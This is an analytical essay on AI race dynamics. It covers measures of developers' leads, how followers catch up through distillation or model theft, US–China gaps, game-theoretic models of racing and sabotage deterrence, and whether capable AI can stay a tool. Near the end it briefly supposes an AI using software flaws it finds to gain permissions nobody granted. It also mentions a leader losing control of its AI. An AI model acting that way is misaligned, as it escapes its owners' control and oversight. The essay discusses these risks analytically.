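These ratios are hard to interpret, but the scale used by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, offers one possible meaning. On that scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, much as in the chess ratings that Kokotajlo borrowed. Doubling the odds therefore takes about 120 points. That would raise a model's success rate from half to two-thirds, or from 90% to about 95%. A customer who cannot tolerate mistakes may care more about the second improvement, because it nearly halves the failures.

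A ratio can also measure how much work each developer does. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model, but the copies are no cleverer. The developer might write twice as many routine programs and still miss an idea that a slightly better model would have found.

Ratios between most test scores are not meaningful. Astra scores 167 on Epoch's Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scores 150, but this does not make Astra 11% more capable, because zero on the index is not zero ability. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would become 34% without any change in the models. And no test score measures how much more money or power the better model would bring its owner.

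Measuring a lead in time avoids the problem of units, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag can be measured in two directions. The backward lag is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's latest, and the forward lag is how long the follower will need to match the leader's latest.

The two answers can differ a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index in June on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could know how long Z.ai would need to reach that score. Nearly all published lags are measured backward, like the 3.4 months here.

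### How followers catch up

The knowledge that something works is the easiest thing to copy. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. It also reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

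Published papers and staff moves reveal more about rivals' methods, but they help leaders as well as followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for its smaller French rival Mistral, and others have gone the opposite way, often for more money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

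Followers can also ask a rival's better model many questions and train their own models to give similar answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model. One smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The smallest scored only 28.9%, so a follower cannot transfer all of a model's ability to a very small one.

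Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they progressed this way.

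A newcomer can also narrow the gap by starting from the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but this alone only brings it level with everyone else who downloaded the same model. Stealing a closed model's parameters would close the gap fastest, because the thief would have the model itself. The thief would still need chips to run it, and the copy would become outdated unless the thief could improve it or steal the next one.

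The leader can block most of these routes by no longer publishing, hiding the model's reasoning from customers, or keeping its best model for internal use. Keeping methods secret has little downside for the leader, but withholding the model gives up the revenue that would pay for the next one.

### Ten times the computing power

A shortage of computing power is harder for followers to get around than secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI points out that a more efficient training method closes this gap only if it helps the poorer developer more. A method that halves the computation both developers need to train the same model leaves a tenfold advantage unchanged.

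New ideas fail this test, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and the richest companies can run the most. Copying helps both sides to some extent, except for training on a rival's outputs, from which only the side with the worse model has much to learn. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that such training can reduce the computation a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. A fourfold reduction would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computation to two and a half times.

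This would explain why the followers have stayed close without overtaking. It also means that their position depends on access to the best models' outputs and to chips, both of which the leaders and their governments can partly control. Epoch AI expected the gap between China and the United States to narrow little over the next two or three years, but was less sure about the period after that because China may learn to make better chips.

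Computing power does much less to separate the leaders from each other. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta can all afford enormous data centres, so a scarcity of chips protects a small group of companies without favouring any one of them. That could change if AI begins to do most of the research, because the company with the best model and the most chips could then run the most automated researchers.

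Who leads also depends on when developers fully automate AI research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects one of today's American front-runners to be ahead if that happens by the end of 2027. If it takes until 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and if it takes until 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. These are guesses in what Forethought calls a rough research note, but the reasoning is sound, because a lead is much less secure if a developer has to defend it for twenty years rather than one.

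### Seven weeks at the top

After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by o1, was 98 days.

This is strong evidence that no model stays ahead for long, but weaker evidence about developers, because a company that overtakes itself counts as a change. For example, o1 replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days. OpenAI therefore held first place for 194 days in a row, about four times the median. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then replaced GPT-5.

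Other changes of leader may not have happened, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. After Epoch revised its estimates, GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 0.3 points, a difference too small to matter in practice.

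We can learn more about followers by comparing open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models of early 2026 were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. At the index's usual pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right, because scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and the best closed models may have gained more than usual in those four months.

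Public tests may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight, though it describes its data as imperfect. But the lag has clearly fallen since the early days. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

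The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated networks. One exercise requires 32 steps to break into a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the long exercise, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying any of the results to other abilities.

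Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, after the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had ever seen. AISI's test could not show how quickly open models would repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so it was roughly level with the closed models of early 2026, before the jumps. The lag may therefore have stopped shrinking, although AISI and Epoch used different tests.

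### China and the United States

Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, was about eight months behind.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one type of web programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the end of a lead that American officials had estimated at six to twelve months. Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index that month but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that British and American government testers also found it far behind at offensive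 hacking. The article suggests that training on rivals' outputs may explain the gap. A developer using this method can learn only from the answers a rival gives its customers, and American companies try to block requests for help with hacking.

Percentage figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI have caused much confusion. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

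Seven weeks later, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a difference of 28% rather than 3%. Chinese developers had not fallen that much further behind in under two months. The two figures probably come from different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. Percentage differences in these scores also mean little, because a 3% gap could represent a week's progress or a year's.

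The latest estimate of the lag in months is the longest for some time. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that China's lag, then three to six months, might grow to as many as nine. It gave two reasons. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, which had reportedly led Z.ai to delay releases. American developers had also made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

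Tom's Hardware is a trade publication, and its figure of nine months is a projection. But the direction is believable, because both reasons concern the two things followers depend on most. The Cipher Brief's unsourced estimate of two to three months now looks too short, and Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 estimate of six to twelve months looks about right again.

Nobody seems to know how large a lead American developers would need to slow down for safety, or whether six months or so would be enough. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. If people always want a larger lead, a growing lead will not make anyone feel safe enough to slow down.

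### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these comparisons are based on public release dates, but a developer's staff may have used a model for months before its release. Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for three months, and the follower releases its own immediately. A public lag of four months is then a real lag of seven. If the follower also waits three months, the real lag is four. So private use hides a bigger lead only if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does.

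Some leading developers have better systems than they sell. The model that produced OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, and METR found more acceleration at Anthropic when it included unreleased models. Epoch's data list a Google DeepMind mathematics system as "Unreleased", with no score. Nobody outside these companies can say how much the public rankings leave out, and Chinese developers may have private models too.

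Private use could slow copying as well as hide a lead. A follower cannot train on the outputs of a model that it cannot query, so the most effective form of copying would stop working on the newest models. OpenAI already restricts Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of approved users. If several companies restricted whole models in this way, followers would learn from increasingly outdated systems, and the rate of copying, a, would fall.

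For now, companies need customers too much to keep their best models private for long. That would change if using a model for their own research became more valuable than selling access to it. Published estimates of the lags between developers would then be least reliable when governments most needed to know who was ahead.

### Being first to market

A company can also turn an early technical lead into a commercial advantage that outlasts the lead. Economists usually look for this advantage in scale, switching costs, and control of scarce inputs.

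Scale helps because training a model costs the same however many people use it. A company with ten times the customers can pay a tenth as much per customer, or train a much more expensive model for the same cost per customer. But the leading developer also pays to discover what works, and a follower that copies the results avoids part of that cost. According to Epoch AI, research is the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

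Customers can easily switch between ordinary chatbots, as Furman argues, but switching may become harder. According to a newsletter in Mint, companies will compete less over test scores and more over who best knows a user's habits, workplace and memories. In its example, a finance office teaches Microsoft's Copilot the steps of its monthly report once and then reuses them. The office would have to teach those steps again if it moved to another assistant. But the newsletter also describes a new open format from Google that stores a company's procedures as plain text files. If such formats become widely used, customers will be able to take their instructions to another assistant.

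Chips, electricity and experienced researchers are scarce, and an early success helps a company raise the money to secure them. But a latecomer that is already rich can still compete. The same newsletter reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told employees that an unreleased Meta model had caught up with GPT-5.5. That is only the company's own claim, but Meta did have the money to try again after its earlier models disappointed.

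OpenAI is the obvious test, because ChatGPT was the first AI product of its kind to win a mass market. The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026), reported that OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year. The same month, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's were running at over $65 billion a year at the end of July. Reuters relied on an unnamed source, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also put Anthropic above $65 billion. They credit its growth to programming and other tasks that a model carries out over many steps.

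If these figures are right, OpenAI, which had the first mass product, had fallen behind within four years. By the end of September it may have been in front again. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which relied on unnamed sources, implies that OpenAI's sales rose by more than half in about seven weeks. That is possible but surprising, and the reports may have counted different things. None of these figures is an audited annual total, and they are too rough to show which company is bigger. They do show that OpenAI's early start did not keep a competitor from reaching a similar size.

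Many early leaders in older industries later lost their lead. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, mentions Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia, and thinks OpenAI could lose its lead too because of high costs and strong competition. When Smith raised these worries with current and former OpenAI staff, they replied that the worries didn't matter because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith compares this reply to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize outweighs every ordinary consideration, and says it rests on the belief that even a one-day lead wins everything.

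If AI capability grew so fast that it approached infinity at a finite time, a company one day ahead of its rival would be only twice as capable one day before reaching that point. It would then have to defeat every competitor within hours, using a system its staff had barely had time to test.

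## Could a lead be turned into economic or military dominance?

To gain power over its rivals, the developer with the best AI must turn it into income or weapons before they can respond. Income depends on millions of customers and workers changing what they do, and military power depends on how the other side can still retaliate.

### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from using a major new technology widely than from inventing it. He disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits until others catch up. A general-purpose technology such as electricity produces most of its benefits outside the industry that makes it, as one sector after another adopts it, which takes decades.

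In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding's explanation is that machine tools and standardised parts spread through much more of American industry, helped by the many ordinary mechanical engineers the country trained. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding points out that American firms had used computers across more of the economy.

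A country with worse AI could gain more from it by using it more widely. Suppose the leader's AI makes any firm that uses it 30% more productive, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. Productivity across the economy rises by 6%. If the follower's older AI makes firms only 20% more productive but three-fifths of its economy uses it, productivity there rises by 12%.

Ding's cases are good evidence about how one economy overtakes another over a generation, but much weaker evidence about a lead that someone hopes to exploit within a year, or about a technology that might partly adapt itself to each business.

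### What firms got out of AI in 2026

So far, much of AI's ability has not translated into business results. The share of American firms that report using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that pace it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, though adoption rarely grows at a steady rate.

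McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier. This does not prove that AI's benefits have stalled, because AI could be adding more profit at the firms that had already seen some.

Even in software, where AI is strongest, much of the gain in coding does not lead to more releases or downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The 180% and 30% figures are about what we would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the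 rest went no faster. Better AI could raise releases more easily than downloads, because people have only so much use for new software.

These losses affect both leaders and followers, but they are worse for a leader, because its lead may end before its firms have profited from it.

### AI that does whole jobs

Today's AI systems mostly help with parts of jobs, so a firm has to reorganise its work around them. People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly reply, with good reason, that an AI able to do a whole office job would need much less reorganisation. It could join the company's email, take instructions from a manager and ask colleagues questions, like a new employee who works from home. Aschenbrenner calls this a "drop-in remote worker" and thinks it might be easier to adopt than the weaker systems before it. The economic value of AI could then jump even if its abilities had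 risen smoothly.

The 2026 figures cannot refute this, because they describe systems that are not yet drop-in workers. The reply is also consistent with the history of electricity, since factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors but can hire another clerk without doing so.

But a new employee also needs access to confidential files, a manager who trusts them and sometimes a professional licence. A firm would have to settle who was liable for the AI's mistakes. Much of the economy also involves physical work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that AGI will replace human thinking entirely at no marginal cost. This goes too far, because every additional AI worker would need computing power and electricity. If firms wanted millions of AI workers at once, the supply of chips would limit how quickly they could get them.

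Drop-in workers could therefore make the gains from AI arrive in years instead of decades. But one developer could dominate the economy only if those gains also arrived before its competitors had drop-in workers to sell.

### What it would take to dominate a nuclear power

A country with a much larger economy could once build an army that its smaller neighbours could not resist. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons ended this advantage and that AGI is unlikely to restore it, in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but it is quite safe from invasion because it can destroy an enemy's cities with nuclear weapons without first defeating the enemy's army.

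Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and strength usually win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it may win if it cares more about the outcome. He therefore doubts that even enormous economic growth would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

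To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even for a country with superintelligence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose the target has 200 weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% raises the chance of destroying them all to 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of retaliation. The attacker would not know whether its chance against each weapon was 99% or 99.9%, because nobody can rehearse such an attack in full. AI could produce better simulations, but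 they would depend on assumptions that nobody could check beforehand.

The calculation changes if one fault can disable many weapons at once. An AI might cause such a fault by breaking into the rival's command system, and hacking is one thing the leader in AI could do quickly. Fearon responds that states can isolate these systems from outside networks and distribute codes on paper. He adds that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the damage.

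A perfect defence would be at least as difficult. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a state that could no longer rely on them could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defence.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for rivals that have time to react. But a state would take many of the countermeasures he describes, such as adding decoys and better isolating its command systems, after noticing the danger, and they could take years. A leader that gained the ability to disarm its rival within a few months might act before these defenses were ready. Similar delays would slow the leader's own new weapons, which need factories, supplies and trained soldiers, so its best hope would be an attack that relied mostly on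 software.

A lead in AI could also be valuable without giving its owner dominance over a nuclear power. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country to seize territory that a nuclear rival considers less than vital. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear-armed ally either. A large lead in AI could give its owner a great deal of power over them.

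### Level 30 against level 15

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a small lead would be enough for dominance, even without nuclear weapons. They imagine AI passing through numbered capability levels and suggest that a decisive advantage might depend on the size of the gap, such as having level 30 when the rival has level 15. Supporters of racing seem to think that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level behind. But an AI that could overwhelm a rival with today's systems might be unable to overwhelm one with almost equally good AI.

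If developers pass two and a half levels a month, a six-month lead is a lead of fifteen levels, so claims that a few months could be decisive might be true even if no single level is special. But AI at a high level might make it possible to defend against AI at still higher levels.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite a 2023 paper in which Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of general-purpose technologies to argue that advances in AI would probably not bring military dominance quickly. On this view, armies depend heavily on large numbers of the right weapons, such as drones. A country might have an excellent design at level 30 and still need a long time to build the drones, especially if progress in robotics remained slow.

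The follower could also steal the leader's model and, with enough chips and skill, jump from level 15 to level 30 overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a five-point security scale, where five means being able to withstand a high-priority operation by a powerful state. They put AI companies at two or three, and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to four or five.

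If theft failed, the rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, a danger that Katzke and Futerman also stress.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive. AI might help the leader secure its computers, and an intelligence explosion might open up a large gap before anyone could respond. They reply that such an explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it does not show that the leader's AI would fail to overpower the rival.

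### Threatening to wreck a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, so none would try. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

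This depends on states being able to carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive but describe a similar difficulty. If AI made the largest projects resistant to hacking and spies, only missiles could still threaten them, and a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.

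They also expect any such deterrence to be temporary. A state can destroy a building full of chips but not the knowledge of how to train models more efficiently. As methods and chips improved, developers could eventually build models more capable than today's best without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. In the meantime, deterrence might allow time for safety research or an agreement.

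Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A missile launch is a definite event, while an AI project could go from acceptable to intolerable without any visibly new activity. Each government would have to guess where the other had drawn the line.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make American AI harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever military uses of AI an adversary develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this worked, losing the race would be less dangerous, and there would be less reason to attack the leader or to race at all.

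### Racing because the other side might

A simple game illustrates how the decision to race can depend on what governments think the prize is worth. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets w points, the perceived value of the prize, and the other gets 0.

A state whose rival holds back gets 3 for holding back too and w for racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if w is at most 3. If w is above 3, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is stable for any w, because a state whose rival races gets 1 for racing too and 0 for holding back. When w is below 3, the game is the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

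Even when restraint is stable, it requires some trust. By the same calculation as in their example, a state does better by holding back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than 1/(4 − w).

| Value of racing alone (w) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 33% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 2.5 | more than 67% |
| 3 | never better to hold back, and equal only at 100% |
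| above 3 | always better to race |

*Against racing to AGI* starts with w, the payoff from winning, at 4 and lowers it to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but when w is exactly 3, a state never does better by holding back, and it does better by racing if there is any chance that its rival will race. The two authors warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order. Their case would be much stronger if w were clearly below 3, as it might be if winning alone brought a serious risk of losing control.

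A government has to act on its estimate of w, which may be wrong. Suppose there is no dividing line and w, the value of racing alone, is really 2. If both governments believe in a line and think w is 5, they will both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

The governments may race even if neither believes in the line. If each knows that w is 2 but thinks the other believes it is 5, each will expect the other to race and will race too.

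Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI work this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to an AGI development. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than in office, but real officials would also have to act on their own idea of what AGI was.

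False beliefs could also start a war. In the same RAND collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if a disarming first strike were technically impossible, a government might attack because it feared its rival would soon be capable of one. Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But being told that a rival was three months from AGI might alarm a government more than not knowing.

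Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state that starts racing will help convince its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025, they argued that no true race between states had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. If they were right, American claims that China was already racing risked starting a race.

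### RAND's two models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, separate the value of winning from the chance of winning. A is the value of being first and B the value of being second. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating a rival that races. If either country races, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Mutual restraint is stable when

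(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by racing while its rival is careful. Suppose being first is worth 100 points, being second is worth 20, and x is 0.3. Racing then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16 points. Restraint is stable if the danger lowers each country's payoff by more than 16 points.

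In the formula, the incentive to race depends on how quickly followers catch up. If the second country can soon copy most of what the first one built, B is close to A and there is little reason to race. If being second is better, because the follower avoids the leader's mistakes, a country does best not to race, whatever the other country does. Abraham and colleagues mention such a second-mover advantage as a possibility that would change their results.

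In a second version, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is what a country earns per round if both are careful, and F is what it earns by racing alone. If each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

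With the same numbers and a danger of only 6, racing has a net advantage of 10 points in the round when AGI arrives. To make up for this, the careful policy must earn about 1.1 points more per round than racing if p is 0.9, and 10 points more if p is 0.5. An agreement is therefore harder to keep when both countries think AGI is near. Racing may well also bring in more money in the meantime, through faster progress on ordinary AI, and that would make an agreement even harder to keep.

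The threat of future punishment can help deter a country from racing. If the other country would respond by racing from then on, the short-term gain may not be worth it, provided AGI is probably still far off and both countries do better per round when both are careful. This works only if each country can detect when the other is racing.

Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change, so they assume a dividing line rather than test for one. They also assume that exactly one of two countries reaches AGI first, that the two are alike, and that both see the same risks and rewards. Their model shows how states would behave if they all believed in the line, so a government that used the model to prove there was a race to win would be reasoning circularly.

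RAND's other model has gloomier results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but that each country does better by sabotaging the other. In this model, sabotage, which is supposed to keep the peace under MAIM, is a normal part of competition. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse.

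Game theorists usually expect repeated rounds to help cooperation, and in Abraham and colleagues' model they can, so the effect of repetition apparently depends on the rest of the game's setup. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended. In both models, shared danger can restrain states.

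### The "suicide region"

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion, that the risk of a shared catastrophe will not stop a race, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan's model covers the final decision to deploy AGI, when two equal competitors are already racing. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that both sides suffer the same loss if the AGI goes wrong.

Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other side. It has a 50% chance of working safely and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each side would lose 1,000. The side that deploys it also loses 10 either way. Deploying first is therefore worth 50 − 500 − 10, or −460 on average. Letting the rival deploy is worth −500, because the catastrophe is just as likely and there is no chance of gaining the 100. So each side deploys, even though it expects a large loss.

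Making the catastrophe twice as bad changes the two values to −960 and −1,000. The difference is still 40 points in favour of deploying, because the harm from the catastrophe is included in both values and cancels out. With these numbers, a side wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, but it can expect to benefit only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, and it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

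The danger cancels out only because the rival is certain to deploy. It also cancels out in the model of Abraham and colleagues once one country races, since both countries then suffer the harm c whether or not the second one races too. They find that danger can prevent a race because they also consider the case where neither country has started one.

Suppose instead that when one side waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and that the waiting side loses nothing if the rival also waits. Waiting is then worth −500q, which is better than −460 whenever q is below 92%. So even a small chance that the rival will hold back, anything above 8%, makes waiting worthwhile. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, a chance above 4% is enough.

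Tan also assumes that the loser has no credible way to retaliate. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second would keep its independence, so it would have less reason to take such a gamble to come first. Tan suggests reducing the stakes by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, his formula would require a share of about 49.5%. That might be possible for profits, but it is hard to see how a state with a decisive military advantage could credibly promise to share it.

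In Tan's model, a side that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe but the rival's has only 40%, letting the rival deploy is worth −600 instead of −500, and it will deploy if it thinks the rival is more than about 77% likely to do so. Both sides may believe they are the more careful one, although they cannot both be right.

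## Can a highly capable AI be kept as a tool?

A state or developer benefits from deploying powerful AI before its rivals only if the AI does what its owner wants. One way to make this more likely would be to keep the AI a tool, which acts only as its user directs, rather than let it become an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps of its own choosing.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued more than a decade ago for AI that works as a tool. In his account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows the answer to its user, while an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps, which shows a route. He thought programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out, and he expected AGI to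 work as a tool by default.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan also think people can keep very capable AI as a tool. In their writing on AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They think Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and also ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if people let it.

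On this view, people can stay in control of AI at any level of capability. A hospital could use a superhuman diagnostic system and still require a doctor to sign every prescription. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to have strong business reasons to deploy AI only with adequate oversight, as has happened with self-driving cars, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

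The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the two are not fully independent. An AI that can find unknown flaws in software may be able to use them to get permissions that nobody gave it. Its owner can then limit its access only as far as the owner's security holds.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

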